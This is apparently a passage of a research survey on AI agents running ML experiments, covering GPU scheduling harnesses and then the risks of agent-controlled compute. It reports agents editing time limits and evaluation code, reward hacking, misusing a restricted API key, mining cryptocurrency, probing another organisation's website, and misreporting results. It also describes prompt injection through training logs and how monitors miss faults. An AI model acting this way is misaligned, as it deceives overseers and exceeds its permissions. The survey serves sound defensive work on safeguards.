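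Written guidance can help when it covers more than keeping GPUs busy. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents had eight GPUs for 12 hours per task but often left them idle, partly because they ran experiments one at a time that could have run in parallel. *ENPIRE* (2026), which has agents train robots, also reports that agents start too little training in parallel. In the first paper, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement over published baselines rose from 10.4% to 20.1% with written instructions. The instructions also covered finding ideas and an hourly self-review, so the advice on managing experiments may account for only a small part of the gain.

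### A written plan and a program to run it

The harness in *ComputeWise* makes the agent decide what each job is for before any job starts:

1. The agent copies the decision rule from the brief and names the candidates.
2. It lists every job the rule could require, with a guessed length for each. It marks the cheapest job that could rule out a candidate as a check. The candidate's other jobs wait until it has passed its checks.
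3. If the rule depends on a value that appears during a run, the plan names the log line to watch. If the question might be settled early, the plan sets interim looks, which are tests at fixed points before all the results are in.
4. A program of 3,634 lines of Python then starts the jobs. It gives each free GPU the job with the longest chain of work behind it, and corrects the guessed lengths from the pace shown in the logs.
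5. When a check finishes, the program sends the result and its comparison value to a helper agent, which decides whether to reject the candidate.
6. If the helper rejects it, the program stops that candidate's running jobs and removes the rest from the queue.

In one run of the task about cache methods, Sonnet chose two short evaluations to check each method. After 30 minutes, a helper learned that one method had scored 59.96 and the uncompressed model 62.42. The gap of 2.46 exceeded the permitted 2 points, so the helper rejected the method seven seconds later. The program stopped one evaluation and dropped two others, including the 8.1-hour one. Within half an hour, the helpers had rejected six methods and removed 21 of the plan's 36 evaluations. The run took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for Sonnet without the harness.

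To combine the results, Pakhomov and colleagues take the median reading for each pair of a model and a task, and add up the amounts above 1:

excess = Σ max(0, median reading − 1)

For three Claude models, the harness cut the total by about 90%, from 23.3 to 2.5, and improved 25 of 26 pairs. A version for Codex removed 63% of the excess for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Across all five models, the total fell by 82%, from 31.3 to 5.6.

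The excess fell by 82%, from an average of 0.80 to 0.14 over the 39 pairs. Total GPU time for a typical task fell by less, about 37%, from about 1.8 times the careful schedule to about 1.14 times.

With most models, the GPU time saved is still easily worth more than the extra tokens. A run with a Claude model typically cost between $0.17 and $14.89 in tokens. On 25 of the 26 pairs, it freed between 1.2 and 57 GPU-hours, worth $8 to $394. Astra cost much more, up to $182.62 a run, and at that price the harness would have to free about 27 GPU-hours to break even.

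In an earlier version, agents carried out a similar plan by hand. This was enough when one early result was decisive, with readings of 1.02 on one of the five-setup tasks. But when agents had to fit 40 jobs into nine hours, the median was 1.27 for Haiku and 1.13 for Sonnet, compared with 1.00 when the program ran the plan. The plan therefore seems to prevent unneeded work, while the program is more useful for running jobs in the right order over many hours.

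### What the plans got wrong

The program can stop a comparison early only at the points set in the plan. In the three-optimizer comparison at 95% confidence, the careful schedule stops after training 24 of 49 models. Opus included interim looks in 15 of its 16 plans and Sonnet in 12 of 16, but Haiku never did. Plans with interim looks had readings between 0.64 and 1.30. Seventeen runs without interim looks trained all 49 models and, where they had a reading, took just over twice as long as the careful schedule. Some of those plans deliberately chose a single final test, which is statistically valid but takes more GPU time.

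In the eight-GPU task, every plan underestimated the length of the 8.1-hour evaluation relative to the other jobs, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. The program therefore started the evaluation too late in 45 of 47 runs, and 28 had a reading of 1.25 or more. The program also predicts a job's length from other methods on the same workload, which makes an unusually slow method look faster than it is. Even with the true length in the plan, it would have started the evaluation immediately in only 21 of the 47 runs.

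In another run, the plan gave a text pattern for finding the deciding log line, but the pattern never matched. The program gave no warning, so the jobs kept running, and the reading was 1.34. A harness could prevent this by testing the pattern on the first few log lines and waking the agent if nothing matches.

Ambiguous briefs also caused waste. Two briefs requested "each setup's mean", although one setup fails on speed six minutes into its first run. In 11 of 12 Codex runs, the agent trained that setup to the end, and the readings were 1.34 to 1.40. It's debatable whether this counts as the agent's mistake.

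The results probably overstate how well the harness would do elsewhere, because the researchers tuned it on the same nine tasks they tested it on. They also revised the simulator during the study, and on five tasks the harness runs used a later version than most of the unaided runs, though the revisions didn't change the job times. For unaided Claude models, 24 of the 26 medians come from only two or three runs each.

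The simulator exaggerates some of the waste. It halves each job's speed when two share a GPU, but in two pairs of small evaluations on real hardware, each job kept 82–89% of its speed. Correcting for this on one of the table tasks would lower Opus's median reading from 1.41 to 1.23, just below the threshold for waste. The nine-optimizer result is too large for such corrections to explain.

All the jobs in the benchmark also existed before the agent started, and each used one GPU. An agent that designs each experiment based on the last result can't list every job in advance, so it would have to revise its plan as it goes.

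### Campaigns on real GPUs

*Athanor* reports how four Claude Opus 5.5 agents used 32 GPUs over 104 hours to post-train a small language model. Jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of 3,315 available GPU-hours (93%), but GPU readings showed computation during only about 75% of the available hours, a difference of about 600 GPU-hours. GPUs were nearly idle for at least 155 of those, waiting for the longest answer in a batch of rollouts, and start-up took about 90 more.

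The GPUs were idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time, although the agents were working only about 9% of the time. Each agent kept several jobs running, and the system woke it as soon as a result arrived. By contrast, in one of Opus's unaided runs on the data-filter task in *ComputeWise*, all four GPUs were idle for two hours between two groups of training jobs. That run took 3.68 hours, while another with the same 16 jobs took 1.74 hours.

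It is harder to judge how much of the 93% was useful, because the agents' goal was to raise a score as far as possible and no rule defined when they had done enough. The best score rose from 16 to about 60 for the first $2,400, or roughly $55 a point. The last six points cost about $8,000, or $1,300 a point. The agents also re-evaluated 23 of their best checkpoints. A narrow rule might count this as unneeded work, but it showed that the first scores had been 0.4 points too high on average and helped the agents avoid choosing a checkpoint that had scored well by chance.

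Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe a slower campaign in which one agent worked for ten weeks to improve an image classifier. It submitted about 150 jobs to a shared cluster and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median run lasted 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. The agent ran one experiment at a time so that it could tell which change had caused each result. After submitting a job, it ended its turn instead of polling. Other users can run jobs on the cluster's GPUs while the agent thinks, so working this way takes more calendar time but need not leave GPUs idle.

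The waste in this campaign came from the choice of experiments. The first accepted change produced about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. Later in the same phase, the agent tested 29 ideas, mostly small changes to settings, and kept six, which gained an average of 0.17 percentage points each. The agent kept testing similar ideas long after they had stopped producing useful gains, until the researchers gave it access to the literature.

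The same thing happened in the last phase, when only two of 18 ideas helped. In its notes, the agent called for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but it usually then proposed another variation on the same design. The researchers ended the campaign and skipped a final validation run of about a week on H100 GPUs, because the result wouldn't have changed their conclusions. The agent's instructions didn't include a check for whether a run's result could change the conclusions, and used the same keep-or-discard rule as Karpathy's loop.

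## What can go wrong when an agent controls experiments and compute?

An agent that edits a training script, launches it and reads the score can raise the score without improving the model. Its access to GPUs, keys and other people's machines creates further risks, and its account of what happened may be wrong.

### Changing the limit or the measure

An early case comes from *The AI Scientist* (2024), a paper by the Japanese company Sakana AI and academic partners about agents that run experiments and write papers. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, an agent sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The researchers recommended running such agents in a restricted environment.

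Agents have also cheated to raise the scores they were told to improve. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise a small language model's score on a chosen benchmark. In early trials, one agent modified the evaluation software to inflate its score. Another downloaded a model its makers had already tuned instead of training the one it was given. The researchers tightened the instructions and added a language-model judge that reads each run's code and data. If the judge detects cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

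In a later set of runs, the judge still raised 23 flags for rule-breaking across five agents, most often because an agent had trained on the benchmark's own test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average, 21.6% against 23.2%, and no flags, so the evidence for that pattern is weak. The judge can also miss violations and flag runs that broke no rules.

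Making the evaluation code read-only prevents direct edits, but an agent can still exploit flaws in the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested this with three small prediction tasks. In one of them, each row comes from a source such as a user or a device, and the value to predict is

y = β·x + b + noise

where x holds the row's 50 features and b is an offset that belongs to the source. An honest model can learn β, but it can't work out b from the features. Because the same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, a program can look up each source's offset and get an excellent public score. A hidden test set contains only new sources, so the lookup is useless there.

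Judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that misses the purpose of the task. Adding a written rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of that drop came from GPT-5.4. Having agents instead assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not lower the rate, which was 56.3% with the assessment and 55.6% without it.

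The judges counted ordinary optimisation that ended up relying on a shortcut, so these figures don't measure deliberate cheating alone. Without the written rule, an agent might reasonably have thought that looking up a known source was good modelling. The 54.0% rate is harder to excuse, since those agents had been warned. Rates also depend heavily on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models on tasks that required a series of tool calls.

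The original autoresearch loop looks less prone to cheating. Prasad and colleagues ran it with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they added pressure to succeed or set unattainable targets. They suspected that its strict procedure helped, especially the requirement to log every experiment. In a small trial on a version of PostTrainBench without its rules against cheating, two of three runs cheated without a logging instruction, and none of three cheated with one. But if logging had no effect, both cheating runs would fall in the group without the instruction by chance one time in five. The agents in the main experiment also had to log their work, and most of their runs still relied on shortcuts.

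Hidden test data is a stronger safeguard. On the two tasks scored by prediction error, the typical gap between hidden and public error was 1.005 for runs classified as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others. The judges who classified the runs saw the hidden scores, so the gap partly reflects how they decided. The hidden data can't be used for training, and every candidate needs a second evaluation. The harness must also keep the hidden scores from the agent, or the agent can optimise against them too.

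The model in training can find a shortcut too. In EvoTrainer, the system that tests changes in separate branches, an early version of a nine-billion-parameter model solved 48.80% of software tasks. Chen and colleagues report that the supervising agent inspected the model's behaviour and found that it was reading reference solutions left in the repositories' version history. After the repositories were cleaned, the score was 31.04%. The best version that didn't use the shortcut later reached 38.16%, so a keep-or-discard loop that accepted 48.80% as the score to beat would have discarded every real improvement.

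### Reporting success that did not occur

An agent can misreport a result even without tampering with the evaluation. The two models that reran near-identical experiments in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* were trying to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, without having seen the paper. According to Owen and Bye, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the published method's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and at similar training times the part of the method that counted achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, but Fable 5 implied in its write-up that it had.

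Rerunning a useless method raises its apparent score because the best of several noisy results is usually above average. If the scores vary with standard deviation σ and follow a normal distribution, the expected advantage of the best run is:

| Runs | Best score above the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of ten runs of a method that does nothing will, on average, score about 1.5 points above a single baseline run. A harness can prevent this false gain by recording every launch, then retraining the final method with several random seeds that the agent didn't choose and reporting the average. This takes a few more full runs, which use a small part of a 3,000-GPU-hour budget if each run is short.

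Retraining can't reveal a false claim of novelty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in its training data, got the highest score by partly copying the published method and building on it. It didn't mention this in its write-up. Someone who knows the literature has to catch the copying. Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the time the agent saves.

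A monitor that reads the wrong evidence can also produce false reports. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have six agents take a machine-learning idea from proposal to paper, with Claude Code running the experiments. Three attempts failed. The agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious faults, and the researchers traced this to the evaluating agent, which relied on reports written during the experiments instead of the raw logs.

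In one attempt, a training job ran into time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The coding agent treated the slowness as a bug and replaced the planned method with a simpler one. Any result from that code would have been about a different idea, even if every number in the report was correct. The agents also kept testing a hypothesis when their baseline scored 95% below established results, which made any comparison meaningless.

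Trehan and Chopra recommend evaluating experiments from raw data, separating the writing of code from its execution, and keeping session logs that later sessions aren't allowed to overwrite. They didn't test these measures separately, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

Newer models can still misdescribe their work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions with numbers that differed enough from those in its code to change what the solution did. Reviewers who read only the description would have thought these solutions were honest. In one test environment, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but only in 7% after the researcher added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%).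 peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate when a model is told it is being tested is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work, and the harness would have to compare reports with code during real jobs.

### Runaway jobs and unauthorised compute

In one run, Sakana's agent also wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of Python processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a checkpoint after every update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. A time limit on each job wouldn't stop the relaunching, because the clock would restart with every new process. The harness needs to limit the total processes, GPU-hours and storage for the whole search, and to enforce those limits from outside the agent's process.

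Token spending needs a limit as well, because a runaway agent may not stand out in the bill when ordinary use is already expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At $6.84 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 3,400 GPU-hours.

PostTrainBench reports a clear case of an agent using a paid service without permission. Some of its evaluations needed a key for OpenAI's models, so the agents were given one and told not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this restriction. Around hour seven, after many failed training attempts, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. Keeping the key in a separate evaluation service would have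 prevented this misuse even if the agent forgot the rule, but that service would have had to be built and maintained.

An agent can also divert GPUs from their intended use. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team at Alibaba trained an agent model called ROME by reinforcement learning. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team traced it to commands that ROME had issued while using its tools. Some of these commands used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which no task had called for. ROME was being trained, not supervising a job, but a supervising agent has the same kind of access to commands and GPUs. A security system outside the training program raised the alarm, which is good evidence for putting limits outside that program.

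Agents can also reach beyond the machines assigned to them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data, and the report isn't about compute. A training job that needs only its data and a package server can run without general internet access, but an agent that looks up papers would then need a separate, filtered search tool.

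In the documented cases of agents stopping the wrong job, such as those in the fruit-fly study, the agents mostly harmed their own work. On a shared cluster, an agent that searches for a process by name could also kill another user's job. The agent's account should therefore be able to stop only the jobs it launched.

### Text in logs that a monitor takes as instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the log as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the log as a command. This is called prompt injection. Training logs contain plenty of text from elsewhere, including samples from the dataset, answers from the model being trained and error messages from downloaded packages. Anyone who can get a sentence into one of these could try to persuade a monitor that a fault is harmless or that it needs to install a package.

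The closest demonstration used agents that maintain online services. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) sent requests that caused errors and put misleading text in the services' logs. Agents that read these logs accepted the false explanation and applied a harmful fix. The study didn't include training jobs, but an agent that reads the log of a failed training run and edits the code goes through the same steps, so it probably faces the same risk.

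The researchers' defence removes text that outsiders can influence before the agent reads the log. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. Removing this text would do more harm in training, because it is sometimes the evidence of a problem. The agent in *Athanor* found its problem by reading answers that looped. One compromise is to give the samples to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a few permitted outputs, such as the share of answers that repeat themselves. The agent that can edit code then sees only those numbers.

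Narrow permissions also limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. The monitors in CoMind and *LLMZero* can answer only CONTINUE or STOP, so injected text could at worst waste some GPU time or end a good run, which the harness could resume from a checkpoint. The same text could do far more harm if the agent reading it is allowed to install packages and rewrite the trainer.

### When the monitor shares the agent's errors

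A second model is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses:

share of runs with an undetected fault = P(fault) × P(monitor misses it, given the fault)

Suppose a coding agent introduces a serious fault in 10% of runs and a monitor misses 20% of faults in general. If the agent's faults are typical, 2% of runs will have an undetected fault. But if both models are wrong about how the same library works, the monitor might miss 60% of this agent's faults, which would raise the figure to 6%. Testing the monitor on bugs from other sources would not reveal this higher miss rate.

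Different models make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one large dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. Choosing a monitor from a different company than the agent therefore helps, though perhaps not much.

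*BAITBENCH* gives a more reassuring result. Its main judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the agents under test, but Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that either was lenient towards its own family. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a family that was not under test, classified 59.5% of runs as reward hacking, close to the main judges' 57.1%. However, these judges received the code, a record of the run, the hidden test scores and a description of the shortcuts to look for. A shared blind spot therefore matters less for them than for a monitor that watches a new kind of experiment and has no list of expected shortcuts.

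A monitor that shares an agent's context can be less reliable than one that shares its model. In Trehan and Chopra's study, the evaluating agent ran on a different company's model from the coding agent, but it relied on the coding agent's reports and repeated its false claims. A monitor should therefore get its rules directly from the harness and its numbers from the raw logs. If it reads only the agent's shortened history, it could miss the same restriction that the agent in PostTrainBench seems to have lost.

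A research system may also reward both the agent and its monitor for a higher final score, which gives the monitor no incentive to report a data leak that raises the score. The monitor's reward should instead depend on whether it detects known faults. A harness can plant faults in copies of real runs and count how many the monitor finds. If the monitor finds all of 30 planted faults, its miss rate on faults of that kind is probably below 10%. The test doesn't need full training runs if the monitor can judge recorded logs. However, planting faults takes engineering time, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

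### Who may propose, approve and execute

In EvoTrainer, Chen and colleagues let the agent analyse results, write new diagnostic tools and propose changes without approval. The agent also drafts launches of new training runs and recommends which versions to keep or drop, but a person has to approve both. The agent kept 33 versions and recorded 20 more that failed. If each launch took ten minutes to approve, approving all 53 would take a person about nine hours.

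Waiting for approval can cost more than the review itself. Eight GPUs sitting idle for eight hours until someone wakes up waste 64 GPU-hours, or about $440. A person can avoid most of this by approving several launches in the evening, with a rule for when each may start. Chen and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without approval, so nobody knows how many bad launches approval prevented. Approval also won't necessarily catch a misleading result. The 48.80% result came from an approved run and looked like a success until an inspection of the model's behaviour revealed the problem.

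Restrictions can also improve an agent's work. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents fixed procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. In each round, the agent must use the benchmark's own evaluation program, check the data for leaks and add one entry to an experiment log. On PostTrainBench, these procedures raised GPT-5.4's average from 23.21 to 26.94. Part of this 3.7-point gain could be luck, because Rank and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs in a separate test of the same agent software. But the procedures also raised scores by 3.6 and 7.5 points in two other combinations of model and software.

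When Yu and colleagues removed the evaluation procedure on one of the base models, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. Removing the logging and planning procedure raised it to 19.6%. These tests show that the procedures make agents more reliable, but not that they stop tampering. An instruction to add entries to a log is weaker protection than a file permission that prevents changes to earlier entries.

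The evidence for the other safeguards is similarly uneven:

| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule against shortcuts | almost none | tested: lowered reward hacking by 6.2 points in *BAITBENCH* |
| Hidden test data | data withheld from training, extra evaluations | tested: exposed gains that didn't carry over |
| Evaluation code the agent can't edit | a person must fix real bugs in it | prevents direct edits, but not shortcuts in the data |
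| Budgets and limits outside the agent's process | may end a slow but healthy run | in use in *RSIGym*; effect not measured separately |
| Separate rights to propose, approve and execute | delay, more software | in use in EvoTrainer and AutoRL; not tested separately |
| Checkpoints and reversible changes | storage, repeated training steps | AutoRL reversed four of 20 changes, but this doesn't undo what the model learned |
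| Records that allow only additions | storage | recommended; tests cover logging, not protection from edits |
| Human approval of launches | reviewers' time, idle GPUs | in use in EvoTrainer; not tested separately |

Protecting the evaluation code from the agent can delay bug fixes. Amazon's evaluation code had bugs, as did Tran and Dang's, and an agent with read-only access can report bugs but has to wait for someone to fix them. AutoRL keeps its evaluation fixed despite this drawback, and Zhang's Deep Researcher Agent also keeps some files out of the agent's reach. The protection has to cover the whole environment, since one agent in *ComputeWise* took its answer from the simulator.

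### How much should an agent do unattended?

One argument for autonomy is that the work is tedious. Salesforce AI Research's *SFR-VibeTrain* describes how researchers submit a job, watch its logs, compare checkpoints, change one setting and start again, and presents an agent that takes over this loop from a chat window. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, report a system that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement, a job that normally takes people weeks. Unattended repair also saves compute, since each failure in AutoRL's 14.7-day run would otherwise have left 224 GPUs idle until an engineer noticed it.

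Agents also seem better at this work than at research in general. Udinmwen reports that, according to OpenAI, agents pass 79% of training-run checks but complete only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Still, they fail about one check in five, which is too many for an agent that can act on its conclusions without review.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* questions how much time autonomy would save. If agents speed up a share a of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

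1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If 80% of the work (a = 0.8) becomes 100 times as fast (s = 100), the whole project becomes only 4.8 times as fast, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before. If people have to check every result, as Owen and Bye found, that checking is part of the work that doesn't speed up. Removing the checks would make the project faster, but it would also let through results like those that agents got by rerunning useless methods.

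More seriously, an agent that tunes rewards and training data can give the model habits that no benchmark measures, because rewards and data determine what the model learns. In the AgentJet word game, the rising reward looked like progress until the researchers read the games and saw that the players were copying each other. A reviewer who approved each launch without looking at the reward code or the games would have missed this.

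AutoRL's corrections to its grader suggest that the changes that most need review may also be the most useful. A sensible division would let the agent restart crashed jobs and adjust numerical settings within fixed limits, while a person reviews every change to rewards or data. In AutoRL's main run, this would have required ten reviews over 273 training steps. The job can continue under the old recipe until someone approves the new one, so the GPUs don't sit idle, but the model will keep learning from any faulty grader until then.
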